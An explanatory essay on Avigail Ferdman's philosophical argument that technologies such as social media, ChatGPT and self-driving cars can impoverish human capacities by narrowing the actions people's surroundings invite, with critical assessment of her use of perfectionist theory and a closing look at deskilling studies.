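# Avigail Ferdman's "Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances"

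## The theories Ferdman brought together

In *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*, Ferdman (2023) asks how digital technology affects how well people live. She argues that people live well by developing and exercising certain basic human powers, which she calls capacities, and that technologies matter because they encourage some uses of those capacities and discourage others. A technology can therefore make lives worse without doing obvious harm, by giving people fewer chances to think, create or make friends.

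Avigail Ferdman heads the Technology Ethics Lab at the Technion and works on technology ethics and political philosophy, according to the Neaman Institute's profile *Avigail Ferdman*. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published her article online on 29 December 2023 and placed it in its 2024 volume, so citations may give either year. The article combines perfectionism, a theory of the good life, with the affordance, a concept from the psychology of perception. Ferdman aims to show how perfectionism can help people who have to judge, regulate or design technology, and she states at the outset that she does not mean to defend the theory. Her conclusions therefore depend on accepting perfectionism, and the article offers little to persuade a reader who rejects it.

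### Perfectionism

In philosophy, perfectionism is a family of views about what makes a human life good, rather than the everyday habit of wanting every detail right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), these views share the claim that some activities, states and relationships are good in themselves, not because anyone desires or enjoys them.

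Perfectionists disagree with hedonists, who hold that a life is good to the extent that it is pleasant, and with desire-satisfaction theorists, who hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. If someone spends every evening on undemanding entertainment, enjoys it and wants nothing more, hedonists and desire theorists would both have to say that this person is doing well. A perfectionist can agree that the enjoyment counts for something and still hold that the life lacks much of what makes a human life good.

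Some perfectionists only list goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Thomas Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, reserves a narrower sense of "perfectionism" for theories that ground the list in human nature, so that each good develops some capacity fundamental to being human. Ferdman starts from the version in his 1993 book of the same name. Richard Kraut, in *What Is Good and Why* (2007), explains the idea in terms of growth. In a line that Ferdman quotes, he writes that people flourish by "growing, maturing, making full use of the potentialities, capacities, and faculties" that they naturally have early in life.

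Ferdman relies most on recent work by Gwen Bradford, who gives a reason to prefer this narrower theory to a bare list. In a passage quoted in Fletcher's *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Bradford writes that the things on the list share "a special relationship to human nature". A perfectionist can therefore explain why they belong there. But this explanation requires an adequate account of human nature, and Dale Dorsey, among others, doubts that there is one.

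### The capacities

Perfectionists disagree about which capacities count. Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that Hurka includes physical capacities and theoretical and practical rationality, while T. H. Green focused on the capacity for moral, deliberative agency. Ferdman writes that scholars generally agree on at least the capacities to know, to be sociable and moral, to create, to use the body and to exercise the will. This somewhat overstates the agreement in the literature, though none of these capacities is an unusual choice.

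The capacity to know covers perceiving, remembering, inferring, planning and deciding. Ferdman describes developing it as acquiring intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, attentiveness and humility. She includes friendship among the social capacities, meaning what Aristotle called friendship of virtue, in which friends take up joint projects over time and make each other's aims their own. This takes empathy and patience. The moral capacity is the ability to tell right from wrong, to give and follow moral explanations, and to work out what a principle requires in a particular case. People exercise the capacity to create when they produce something original and valuable through their own agency. The physical capacities are those of a healthy body.

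Ferdman calls the capacity to exercise the will "chief among the human capacities". She draws partly on Bradford's work on achievement, according to which people who exert great effort to overcome a difficulty exercise a characteristically human power in a way that is valuable in itself. The other capacities also depend on the will, because nobody learns a language, keeps up a friendship through a bad year or stays fit without effort. On her theory, then, a device that makes a task easier may also remove part of what made the task worth doing.

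The capacities are universal, but people need not exercise them in the same way. Depending on their temperaments and talents, some people do best to concentrate on art and others on theoretical study or athletics, and a perfectionist can count all of these as good lives. Ferdman adds that people differ in their bodies, skills, norms and habits, which matters for her later discussion of their surroundings. She leaves open whether human enhancement could add new capacities to the list. On the standard view, a capacity outside human nature would not contribute to flourishing. Antti Kauppinen's version of perfectionism, which drops the appeal to human nature, could include such a capacity.

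### Capacity, activity and output

In "Perfectionist Bads" (2021), Bradford divides flourishing into a capacity, the activity it makes possible, and the output proper to that activity. A person with the capacity flourishes only by exercising it competently and producing a valuable output. Ferdman illustrates this with knowledge. A person has the capacity to know, uses it by considering what is relevant and weighing the reasons carefully, and arrives at new knowledge.

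Her example of why the output alone is not enough comes from Bradford's earlier work. A climber who reaches the summit of Mount Everest has used her reason to plan the ascent, her physical capacities to climb and her will to keep going when it was hard. A passenger whom a helicopter drops at the top has not achieved the same thing, because the value of being on the summit lies in the activity of getting there. The helicopter also illustrates the worry about technology, since it supplies the output and removes the activity.

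Success matters as well as effort, but perfectionists have had trouble accounting for it. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that one version of perfectionism is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure, even though achievement and knowledge both require success. Bradford's scheme at least gives success its own place, in the output.

Bradford devised the scheme to explain what makes a life go badly. Fletcher uses pain to show that we cannot explain badness simply as the idleness or decay of our capacities, even if exercising them is good. A toothache exercises the senses as fully as a pleasant massage does. Kraut had suggested that the sensory system is disordered in pain, but Fletcher replies that pain very often comes from nerves that are working properly.

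Bradford's own answer is that a capacity can operate and yield the wrong output, which she calls "malfillment". For example, someone's capacity to know does this when they reason about a question and end up with a false belief. Bradford holds that this is bad in itself, not merely the lack of something good. She explains pain the same way, as a failure of practical reason, because nearly everyone aims to feel good and a person in pain is failing to achieve that aim. Fletcher calls this a major advance on earlier attempts, but objects that some creatures might feel pain without having any such aim, and their pain would still be bad for them. The objection is serious for perfectionism as a complete theory of well-being, but it is less of a problem for what Ferdman borrows, since she illustrates the wrong output with false belief and not with pain.

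### Virtues and capabilities

Virtue ethics was one of two other approaches to the good life already familiar in technology ethics when Ferdman wrote. Virtue ethicists ask which character traits people need in order to live well, and Shannon Vallor's 2016 work on "technomoral virtues" prompted much of the discussion of which ones they need to live well with technology. Ferdman treats virtue ethics as another branch of perfectionism, one that emphasises dispositions of character, whereas she emphasises innate powers and the activities that realise them. Roughly, a virtue is a trained readiness to use a natural capacity well. The two approaches overlap, since she describes the capacity to know partly in terms of intellectual virtues and draws on Vallor for the empathy and patience that friendship requires.

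The contrast with the capability approach is deeper, but the similar wording makes it easy to miss. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) defines capabilities as what a person is able to do and to be. They combine a person's developed abilities with the political, social and economic conditions for using them. As Nussbaum points out, a citizen who has the education to follow politics and the legal right to vote may be fully capable of voting, even if she never votes. Nussbaum's theory concerns what a decent society should secure for its members, and this society has secured the capability to vote while leaving the citizen to choose whether to use it.

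Ferdman would say that the opportunity adds nothing to the citizen's flourishing if he never exercises his judgement on any moral or public question. He may exercise the same capacities elsewhere, in raising children or settling disputes at work, and a perfectionist would count that towards his flourishing.

Ferdman writes that, for the capability approach, whether people exercise their capabilities is not an ethical concern. This is a little too strong. Nussbaum allows that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them. She also observes that people typically acquire an ability by using it and may lose it when they have no opportunity to use it, which is close to Ferdman's own worry. Nussbaum objects to governments making people live in a certain way, though she allows exceptions, such as compulsory education for children. She also declines to give a complete account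 of what makes a life good, out of respect for different religious and secular views. Ferdman wants such an account. Her claim that capacities are the better measure is fair if the question is whether a technology leaves people actually living well, and not only whether they could.

### Affordances

A perfectionist can describe what it is to exercise a capacity well without explaining where the opportunities to exercise it come from. To explain this, Ferdman draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson writes that affordances are what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so whether a ledge is a seat depends on who comes across it. Physicists can measure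 the ledge in standard units, but those measurements show what it affords only when compared with a particular body.

People seem to perceive such possibilities quite accurately. Chemero's *Affordances* (2024) describes the first published experiment on the subject, from 1984, in which the psychologist Warren asked participants whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their judgements varied with their leg length. Psychologists still argue over whether an affordance is a property of the object or a relation between the object and the perceiver, and Gibson himself was unclear on this. Ferdman defines an affordance as a possibility for action formed by the relation between an agent and its environment.

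Affordances are endless, and people ignore nearly all of them. An apple affords eating even to someone who is not hungry, and a chair affords crawling under. Listing affordances would therefore do little to predict what anyone will do. Withagen, De Poel, Araújo and colleagues (2012), in *Affordances can invite behavior*, drew on industrial design, architecture and phenomenology to argue that some affordances also invite action, and that the invitation depends on the animal and the environment together. Rob Withagen has since distinguished affordances from invitations more sharply in *The Field of Invitations* (2023). Ferdman's argument relies more on invitations than on affordances alone. For example, a phone always affords switching off but may seldom invite its user to do so.

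Ferdman uses the term "field of affordances" for those affordances, out of the countless ones available, that invite a given person to act. Seifert, Araújo and Davids (2024), in *Understanding skilled adaptive behaviour*, likewise tie the field to a particular individual in a specific context. An expert and a beginner can therefore have different fields of affordances on the same website.

Technologies can also impose constraints, which Ferdman defines as ways a technology keeps someone from reaching a goal. Her example is scientific knowledge online, which can be so complex and uncertain that lay readers struggle to learn from it. She also recognises non-affordances, which are objects that a user does not notice or does not see as inviting any action. She counts constraints and non-affordances as parts of the field, which fits poorly with defining the field as a set of invitations. She includes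 them because people usually do not think of an action when nothing around them affords it, as the design researcher William Gaver observed in 1991, and a capacity that depends on that action then goes unused. Ferdman therefore adds affordances to Bradford's scheme to make a four-part framework. Her standard for the field is that it should invite people to meaningful activities that suit their bodies, minds, skills and habits.

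### Surroundings and choice

Before she wrote about affordances, Ferdman had argued that surroundings matter. *A perfectionist basic structure* (Ferdman, 2019) treats perfectionism as an account of what people owe to each other as well as of well-being. "Basic structure" is John Rawls's term for a society's main institutions taken together. Ferdman argues that perfectionists have reason to want a basic structure that enables people to develop and exercise their capacities in meaningful ways. It should make diverse life experiences possible and distribute opportunities in space to create open-minded environments. Otherwise, people who are rich or lucky gain an unfair advantage in developing their capacities.

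In 2023 she cites that paper for the premise that capacities need an environment that triggers them. She adds a warning from the philosopher Christine Sypnowich that capacities may deteriorate or even disappear when people lack such an environment. (Her 2025 term for surroundings that restrict capacities is "capacity-hostile environments".)

Some people will choose not to develop a capacity even when they have every encouragement to do so. Ferdman says her 2019 paper addresses how to respect that choice. The structure she proposes there enables people to develop their capacities without requiring them to. In 2023, however, she writes that a perfectionist could regard the choice as incontinence, the philosophers' word for a failure of self-control, and so as bad in itself. The person may be satisfied with the choice, but on her view a good life depends on realised potential as well as contentment.

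Perfectionists have their own reason to respect choices they think are bad. Many of the goods they value require self-direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so nobody can force another person to achieve them. Others can only improve the conditions under which that person chooses. Ferdman's interest in affordances begins here. She suspects that some choices to neglect a capacity are less personal than they look, because the person may live in a place that offers few invitations to use it.

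## The 2023 argument that technology can impoverish human capacities

Ferdman argues that a technology can leave a capacity so underdeveloped or underused that the person fares badly and doesn't merely miss out on something. She calls such a capacity impoverished. This can happen without anyone injuring or deceiving the person, who may neglect the capacity because little around them invites its use.

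Ferdman's argument depends on the difference between lacking something good, which philosophers call a privation, and having something bad. Following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, Kauppinen (2022) explains in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason* that a privation adds nothing to a person's well-being, while something "robustly bad" subtracts from it. For example, being unhappy is robustly bad, while simply not being happy is a privation. Ferdman uses "unflourishing" to mean faring badly rather than merely lacking some good.

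Ferdman uses this distinction to explain what is wrong with deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse. Other writers had worried that workers' practical knowledge was losing its economic value, that people were losing their moral skills, and that devices were demanding less and less strength and attention. Ferdman interprets deskilling as the impoverishment of basic capacities, which is bad because people flourish only by exercising those capacities competently. Her explanation depends on perfectionism, which she assumes. A hedonist could accept her account of how capacities decline and still deny that the decline makes a contented person's life worse.

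### Four forms of privation

Ferdman sorts privations by what is missing. She treats two of her four forms as neutral and two as bad.

| Form | What is absent | Ferdman's example | How bad it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | A result, although the person uses the capacity competently | Someone weighs all the relevant considerations but forms no new belief | Neutral, or very slightly good |
| No exercise | Any use of the capacity, and so any result | Someone never reflects on the question | Neutral: no gain and no loss |
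| Underdeveloped capacity | Enough development or exercise to produce good results | A totalitarian state keeps children ignorant | Robustly bad, because of false understanding or missing goods |
| Wasted capacity | The development of a potential that the person had | Someone has no access to education | Robustly bad in itself, apart from any lost results |

The neutral forms follow from Bradford's three-part scheme. A person who thinks a question through without reaching a conclusion has produced nothing good or bad, and neither has a person who never considers the question. Ferdman has to go beyond Bradford to explain the bad forms, and the philosophers she draws on are more cautious than she is.

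The example of the ignorant children comes from Kauppinen, who describes cults and totalitarian states that keep children from understanding crucial aspects of the world or, worse, teach them a severely distorted picture of it. The children might be happy and succeed in what they do, but their lives still lack something important. Kauppinen treats a lack of understanding as a privation, and finds robust badness where people inquire badly and fail to understand. He writes that someone who never applies their reason to a question cannot fail at using it, and he concludes that indoctrination is more likely than ignorance alone to produce robust badness. Ferdman, however, takes him to hold that keeping the children ignorant is robustly bad.

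One line in Kauppinen's paper helps Ferdman's argument. He defines unflourishing as frustrating the aim of a capacity "or realizing it to an insufficient degree", which could cover a mind that never develops. But he is writing mainly about reason, and Ferdman extends the argument to friendship, creativity and the body. An undeveloped mind may acquire many false beliefs, but it is less clear what bad output an underused body would produce, other than ill health.

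Ferdman's account of wasted capacity relies on David Machek, who argues that some impoverished lives are robustly bad and not merely empty. Machek limits this claim to deprivations that involve loss or waste. A philosophy professor with dementia suffers a loss because the illness takes away powers she once had. Talented children suffer waste when they don't get the upbringing or schooling that would have developed their talents. Ferdman's example of a person without access to education fits this account well. Machek also suggests, more tentatively, that a whole life of passive pleasure without any worthwhile intellectual pursuit is a kind of waste. Ferdman generalises this to a life without worthwhile intellectual, social, creative or willed pursuits.

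### Adding the environment

In the four-part framework, Ferdman puts affordances in front of Bradford's three parts:

affordance → capacity → activity → output

A child with a talent for drawing might live in a home where a tablet is always within reach and the pencils are in a cupboard. On Bradford's three parts, the child has a capacity to create but does not draw and produces no pictures, which seems to be a fact about the child. Ferdman's extra part directs attention to the room, where the tablet encourages use all day and the pencils hardly do.

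Ferdman thinks that taking affordances into account changes who is responsible for an impoverished capacity. She argues that self-control is not enough when designers have built people's surroundings to capture attention, and that people need institutions and political norms to deal with the problem collectively. If affordances are left out, it is tempting to treat an impoverished capacity as a personal vice and conclude, for example, that someone who cannot concentrate should work on their self-control.

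Her argument from surroundings to unflourishing has six steps:

1. A technology changes a person's surroundings so that they no longer invite a certain action, or invite it much less than the alternatives.
2. People usually do not think of an action when nothing around them affords it, so this person seldom performs it.
3. The person would have exercised a basic capacity through that action, and now exercises the capacity less.
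4. A capacity that a person does not exercise fails to develop, or deteriorates.
5. An impoverished capacity is bad in itself, in addition to the loss of whatever it would have produced.
6. The person therefore fares badly, even if they feel no worse.

Ferdman thinks digital technology makes the opening step more likely. The makers of older tools lost control of them once they left the factory, and users could adapt them to purposes the makers never intended. The makers of connected devices can keep control after the sale, which leaves users less able to adapt them. She adds that the technology currently works this way but does not have to.

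The second step is weaker than it looks. It rests on Gaver's observation, which is about actions that have no affordance at all, whereas a technology that makes an action less inviting usually leaves it possible. The child can still open the cupboard and may well remember that the pencils are there. Ferdman needs evidence that weak invitations have much the same effect as missing affordances, at least over time.

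She also needs evidence that disuse leads to decline. In the 2023 article she mostly relies on Sypnowich's warning, but she says more in a short reply to a critic, *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances* (Ferdman, 2024). There she compares capacities to skills, which people have to keep practising to use competently. A navigation app gives its users directions, so they do not gather information from their surroundings and organise it into knowledge of the area. She cites neuroscience research suggesting that disuse may degrade people's ability to navigate.

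This is better support, but for a smaller claim, because navigation is only one of the many skills that make up the capacity to know. A driver who can no longer cross the city without an app may still reason as well as ever about law or medicine. Ferdman needs a way to tell when losing a skill damages the capacity behind it, and she did not distinguish ordinary skills from core capacities until 2025.

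### When disuse becomes bad

If a man doesn't walk to the shops for a day, he has not exercised a capacity, which Ferdman counts as neutral. If he hardly walks for ten years and his body weakens, she counts the result as bad in itself. She does not say where between these cases the verdict changes. In a footnote, she allows that insufficient exercise may come in degrees but leaves the analysis of those degrees outside the article.

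This is a serious omission, because she offers the framework to people who regulate and design technology, and they would need to know whether the disuse a product causes is harmless or harmful. Without a threshold, two people could agree on how much a product reduces walking and still disagree about whether anyone fares badly as a result.

Ferdman cannot set the threshold very high, because she accepts that people may live well in different ways. A devoted scholar may never draw or take up a sport. If every undeveloped capacity were robustly bad, this scholar's life would contain several such bads, as would almost every life spent becoming good at something. Ferdman could answer that great achievements outweigh these bads, or that each capacity needs only a modest minimum of exercise. The second answer seems more promising, because it would fit her most persuasive example of waste, a life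 of passive pleasure with no worthwhile pursuits. But few technologies could reduce anyone to that life on their own, so a low threshold would make her conclusion apply less often.

Ferdman describes impoverishment as being deprived of the opportunity to exercise a capacity, which might separate the cases better than how much a person exercises it. On this reading, the man who could walk but does not is in a neutral position, while a man whose town has no safe pavements is in a bad one. The distinction is plausible, but it is hard to apply to technologies that draw people away from an activity without preventing it. A tablet on the table does not take away a child's opportunity to draw in the way that a state takes away children's opportunity to learn by closing its schools to them. To call the child with the tablet deprived, Ferdman would have to argue that people can lose an opportunity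 simply because something else is much more attractive. That may be true of young children, and perhaps of adults who use a product designed to be addictive, but it is harder to believe of every adult who prefers the easier option.

### Bradford's scheme and the idle capacity

Even with a threshold, Ferdman would have to explain why an impoverished capacity is bad in itself, which Bradford's scheme does not do. Fletcher points out that Bradford's malfillment does not cover a capacity that fails to operate at all. An underdeveloped capacity to know can be bad in Bradford's sense if it leads someone to a false belief, but not if it is idle and so leads to no belief.

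Bradford also rejected the idea that inhibiting a capacity is bad in itself. She imagined an Einstein whose rational capacities are twice as good as an average person's but who can use them only at half strength, so he performs as well as the average person. Since the average person is faring quite well, it seems odd to say that Einstein is faring badly.

Machek replies that Einstein and the average person might have equal totals made up in different ways. The average person might have two units of good, and Einstein four units of good and two of bad, so inhibition could be robustly bad without making Einstein worse off than the average person. This doesn't establish that inhibition is robustly bad, because someone who agrees with Bradford can give Einstein two units of good and none of bad, and the totals still match.

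Machek has a better argument for looking beyond outputs. An excellent scientist may develop an impressive theory that is false because her collaborators gave her inaccurate data. If a false output counts for more than the quality of her thinking, she fares worse than someone of mediocre abilities who holds only trivial true beliefs. Perfectionists should find this hard to accept, since they admire the developed capacity, so they have reason to give capacities and activities more weight than outputs.

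Ferdman can use this argument only by adding a principle to Bradford's theory. She accurately describes her account as a synthesis of Bradford, Kauppinen and Machek, but she is less careful when she says that, in the language of Bradford's scheme, the badness lies in the impoverishment itself. The scheme lets her locate the problem in the capacity, but her reason for calling the impoverishment robustly bad is the claim about waste. A perfectionist who follows Bradford closely could accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that the person misses some good things.

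### The contented person

Ferdman considers whether leaving a capacity undeveloped harms someone who is satisfied with doing so. She answers that waste is objectively bad, drawing on the "Dual Theory" that Masny (2022) proposes in *Wasted Potential*. On this theory, how good a life is for someone depends both on their well-being and on how far they realise their potential.

Masny's main example is Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century. She had close relationships, sophisticated pleasures and important achievements. But the École Polytechnique would not admit her because she was a woman, and her contemporaries regularly ignored her work. Masny finds her life both heartening and tragic because her well-being was high but she fell far short of what she could have achieved. In his preferred version of this account, the value of a life is the person's well-being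 minus a penalty for unrealised potential.

Masny's theory suits Ferdman in one way, because it holds that obstacles in society do not reduce a person's potential but only stop the person from realising it, so a bad environment makes the penalty larger. But Masny defines potential as the highest level of well-being the person could have reached without a significant change to their own constitution, and does not measure it separately for each capacity. The scholar who never takes up a sport may come close to that level because they concentrate on scholarship. The theory therefore does not imply that neglecting a capacity is always bad.

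Ferdman also changes the theory slightly in her summary by describing its first ingredient as "subjective" well-being, whereas Masny leaves open what well-being consists in. This matters because perfectionists think well-being consists in exercising capacities. If a perfectionist adopted Masny's theory as it stands, an unused capacity would lower the value of a life once as missing well-being and again as unrealised potential, and Ferdman would have to explain why it should count twice.

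Masny calls the theory highly controversial and acknowledges that some people do not share his intuitions. Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, objects that Germain is an impure test because she knew about the obstacles and presumably suffered from them. He imagines Megan, who lived before soccer was invented and could have been its greatest player, though nobody, including Megan, ever knew this. Her life contains 10 units of well-being and could have contained 25, so on Masny's preferred model its value is 10 minus 15, or −5. Her sister also has 10 units but could have reached only 12, so her life scores 8. Fletcher finds it implausible that the sister had the better life. He argues that we can regret that Megan missed a better life without thinking that the life she had was any worse.

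Megan is closer than Germain to Ferdman's contented person, because she feels no lack and her surroundings never invited her to develop the talent. Fletcher adds that if Masny were right, we could almost never know whether a life had gone well, since we would have to know the best life the person could have had. A regulator using Ferdman's framework would face the same difficulty.

The reply therefore achieves less than Ferdman needs. It uses Masny to show that contentment is not enough, but this already follows from the perfectionism she assumes. She needed him to show that the contented person is faring badly and not just missing something good, and for that she relies on a disputed theory that does not count capacities one by one.

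### Exercising the capacity elsewhere

The other objection is that impoverishment is bad but the technology doesn't cause it. Ferdman imagines someone who sends a delivery robot on errands and uses the time saved to go to the gym, and someone who lets ChatGPT do the writing and composes music instead. Each exercises a capacity less in one activity and more in another, and neither seems to have an impoverished capacity.

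Ferdman replies that a repeated activity may become a practice, both for an individual and for a society, and she suggests widening the idea of an affordance to include such practices. One car ride changes little, but if most people in a town go everywhere by car, the town may build for cars, and walking becomes less inviting even for those who would prefer it. People who have fewer reasons to go out may then depend more on deliveries and working from home, which weakens the case for keeping the streets walkable.

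This is a good answer when a capacity depends on shared surroundings or on other people. Nobody can keep up a style of conversation if everyone they know has abandoned it, and a pedestrian cannot build a pavement alone. It also explains how a technology could harm people who never use it. It is a much weaker answer to the example of the person at the gym, because going to the gym is also a repeated activity and can become a practice as easily as ordering deliveries can. To show that a technology impoverishes a capacity, Ferdman would have to compare how much people use that capacity across their whole lives with and without the technology, which she does not do.

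Ferdman begins to give a stronger answer in her 2024 reply, where she argues that technologies designed to be easy or addictive probably undermine the willpower on which the other capacities depend. An errand gives a person a reason to walk whether or not they feel like exercise, while going to the gym takes a new decision each time. If the easy technology has also weakened the person's will, they are more likely to spend the hour it saves on something else that is easy. Researchers could test this by looking at what people do with the time they save, and the answer may well differ between technologies.

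## Verdicts on social media, ChatGPT and self-driving cars

Ferdman tries out her four-part framework on technologies that people were already using in 2023 or expected to use soon. She gives no numbered checklist, but the same five questions recur in her examples, and anyone judging another technology in her way could ask them too:

- Which capacities do people exercise in the activity that the technology changes or replaces?
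- Does the technology widen or narrow the field of affordances, the set of actions that a person's surroundings invite?
- If the field narrows, is the narrowing systematic and lasting?
- Does the technology also affect people who don't use it?
- What economic pressures and social norms surround its use?

The question about lasting change comes from the philosopher Joel Krueger, who writes of the "shrinkage" of a field of affordances. A field shrinks when a platform or place comes to accommodate some activities and not others, and the restriction becomes entrenched in how it works. A messaging service that breaks down for an afternoon removes many affordances but does not shrink anyone's field, because the affordances all return in the evening.

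### Social media

Ferdman applies the framework to social media first, partly because other scholars warn that the distortions of online social life are spreading offline. If they are right, a platform could weaken a capacity that people also need away from screens.

Ferdman's first example concerns the capacity to know. Members of an echo chamber exclude and discredit outside voices until they distrust every source but their own. Ferdman follows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that such environments give people a feeling of clarity, which they normally take as a sign that they can stop inquiring. Members then have little occasion for open-mindedness or intellectual humility. On Ferdman's account, they fare badly both because they hold false beliefs and because they underuse their capacity to know. The argument is convincing about echo chambers but less so about social media, since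 a sect that meets in person can be an echo chamber too. To blame a platform, one would have to show that its design draws people into echo chambers or keeps them there.

Ferdman also worries that social media gives people too little practice in friendship. People on social media can reply when they like and edit what they show of themselves, so they may need less patience, attention and empathy than friends who meet in person. They may come to treat a friend as a contact in a network. Critics usually complain that online friendships are shallow, and Ferdman adds that people who have only shallow friendships may not develop the ability to form deep ones.

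However, Ferdman concedes in a footnote that meeting in person can make socialising harder for some people, such as those who are neurodivergent or socially anxious, and that online contact may give them a chance to exercise their social capacities. Affordances depend on the person, so the same messaging app can expand one user's opportunities for action and reduce another's. It is therefore hard to see how one verdict on social media could apply to everybody.

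Ferdman's last example is Nguyen's account of scored communication on Twitter, now X. In ordinary conversation people have many aims, such as understanding someone or working out what is true. The platform counts the likes on every post, which offers users one simple aim instead, and Nguyen argues that they come to adopt it as their own. Ferdman restates this in terms of the field of affordances. Users can still write a careful reply that only one person will appreciate, but the platform invites them much more strongly to post something popular. She thinks the narrowing is likely to last, because companies profit from it and users who have come to care about scores have little motive to look for a way around it.

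For Nguyen, the harm is that people's values change. Ferdman adds that the social capacity itself suffers, since people who talk for points get less practice at responding to the person they are talking to. The harm Nguyen describes seems easier to establish. Someone who spends a few minutes a day on the platform could start to care too much about likes, but their social capacity would suffer only if talking for points replaced much of their ordinary conversation or changed how they conducted it.

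### One essay written three ways

To illustrate Ferdman's discussion of ChatGPT, suppose a student has to write an essay on whether voting should be compulsory.

A student who writes an essay alone might start with a half-formed idea, perhaps that politicians ignore people who never vote. She expresses it badly, sees that the paragraph isn't what she meant and tries again. Ferdman quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who describes a first draft as "an original idea expressed poorly", along with the writer's dissatisfaction, which guides the rewriting. In the four-part framework, the assignment and the blank page invite the student to write, she exercises her capacities to create and to know, the activity is drafting and revising, and the output is the essay. Even a modest essay adds something to her flourishing if she has done the work competently.

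Now suppose she asks ChatGPT for a first draft and edits it. The draft is fluent and covers turnout, civic duty and the right to abstain. She corrects a date, cuts a paragraph and changes some wording. This takes some judgement, but she never has to find out what she thinks. She also has no idea of her own to compare with the text, so she doesn't feel the dissatisfaction that Chiang describes. The essay may well earn a better mark than the one she would have written alone.

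Ferdman holds that a generated text, however good, adds nothing to the user's own flourishing, because the user did not produce it by exercising a capacity. A student who has ChatGPT write a draft has not written it, just as a passenger flown up Everest by helicopter has not climbed the mountain. Ferdman's claim allows that the text may inform its readers and that the mark may help the student get a job. The claim applies most clearly to a student who hands in the draft unchanged. A student who rewrites half of it has exercised her capacities somewhat and presumably deserves some credit, though Ferdman does not say how much.

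Ferdman also cites Lindsay Brainard's argument that existing AI models lack the curiosity that creativity requires. Ferdman's conclusion does not depend on this argument and would hold even if AI improved. If a model were as curious as a novelist, the essay might be the model's achievement, but it would still not be the student's.

Ferdman considers a single generated essay only a missed opportunity. But it would be bad for the student to rely on generated drafts so heavily that her capacity to create went undeveloped. Ferdman would then regard ChatGPT as "harmful scaffolding". Scaffolding is an external structure that changes how much thinking a task requires, such as a calendar that saves people from remembering dates. It is harmful when it undermines the user's interests.

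The student could also write her own draft and ask the chatbot for objections. It might reply that compulsory voting would bring in voters who know little about the candidates. She then has to decide whether this is true, whether it matters and how to change her argument. Ferdman accepts that such prompting can be part of creative work. If the student would never have thought of the objection herself, the chatbot has widened her field of affordances. But looking for the weak point in one's own argument is also part of the capacity to know, and a student who always leaves this to a chatbot may not learn to do it. The student in this example gains most if she has no tutor and would otherwise have handed in the draft unchanged.

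A student may not be free to choose how she writes. Ferdman points out that students may use ChatGPT because failing a course would put them in economic difficulty, not because they are lazy. If most of the class hands in polished generated essays and the teacher comes to expect that standard, a student who prefers to write alone may get lower marks. Ferdman would call this waste, because the student wanted to exercise her creativity and her circumstances prevented it.

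Ferdman leaves the overall verdict on ChatGPT open. She writes that it depends on how much of the creative activity in writing people hand over to ChatGPT, and whether this shrinks their field of affordances for creativity. She also draws on the philosopher Vincent Blok to suggest that some people may respond to a new tool by trying something unfamiliar, while others use it to stay with what they know. She is less cautious in places, as when she writes that outsourcing a creative activity impoverishes the capacity by making it redundant. This is too strong as a general claim, because the student who asks for objections hands over part of the activity and may still create more than she would have alone.

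### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

A passenger in a self-driving car exercises no capacity in getting to their destination, so for Ferdman the journey adds nothing to their flourishing. She thinks it is good for people to exercise their bodies even on mundane errands, so a passenger who would otherwise have walked or cycled also loses something of value. She cites research indicating that self-driving cars may replace some walking and cycling.

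Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, Ferdman also describes how pedestrians make eye contact, interpret each other's gestures and work out together who gives way, which builds trust. Someone riding alone in a driverless car takes no part in this, since programmers have already settled the rules. The passenger also meets fewer people, so may have fewer chances to exercise the moral capacity.

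Self-driving cars could harm pedestrians who never ride in them. The cars need dedicated lanes, sensors and signs, and are easier to operate safely where few people are on foot. A city that adapts its streets to them may become hostile to walkers and cyclists, while delivery robots take up space on the pavement. This is the article's clearest case of shrinkage, because pedestrians cannot avoid their city's streets as easily as a user can close X, and streets take decades to rebuild. The outcome still depends on political decisions, since a city could require the cars to give way to pedestrians.

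Ferdman accepts that self-driving cars could benefit people who cannot drive. A blind man who can get to choir practice without waiting for a lift gains opportunities to make music and see friends. Ferdman's test is whether the whole system, including the roads and pavements, will increase or reduce opportunities to exercise capacities. But the system may give this man more opportunities while leaving his neighbour with fewer. A planner would have to weigh the gain against the loss, and Ferdman offers no rule for doing so.

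Ferdman's treatment of driving is puzzling. She writes that driving and running errands have no value in themselves, yet she counts walking on an errand as valuable. A driver has to judge speeds, anticipate what other people will do and signal to them, and learning to do this in heavy traffic takes far more effort than walking to the shops. She herself later lists driving, along with walking and cycling, among the activities that use physical capacities.

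Ferdman could reply that an errand's value comes from the capacities a person exercises on the way, not from its purpose. This would explain why a walk to buy milk can be worthwhile, but it would apply equally to the drive. A better reply is that driving has some value but walking usually has more, because it exercises the body much more and brings people face to face with their neighbours. Passengers would then lose more when a self-driving car replaces a walk than when it replaces a drive, and former drivers may be able to spend the journey reading or talking. The strength of Ferdman's worry would depend largely on how many walking trips the cars replace, which transport researchers could measure.

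### Unaided performance after using AI

Ferdman described her analysis of ChatGPT and self-driving cars as speculative because both were so new. Researchers have since begun to test one step in her argument, that people's capacities decline or fail to develop without use. In these studies, people work with AI and researchers then measure how well they do without it. Most of the studies measure skill at a single task, which is much narrower than the capacities on Ferdman's list.

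Colonoscopy is a useful test because many of the doctors who perform it were already skilled before they had AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

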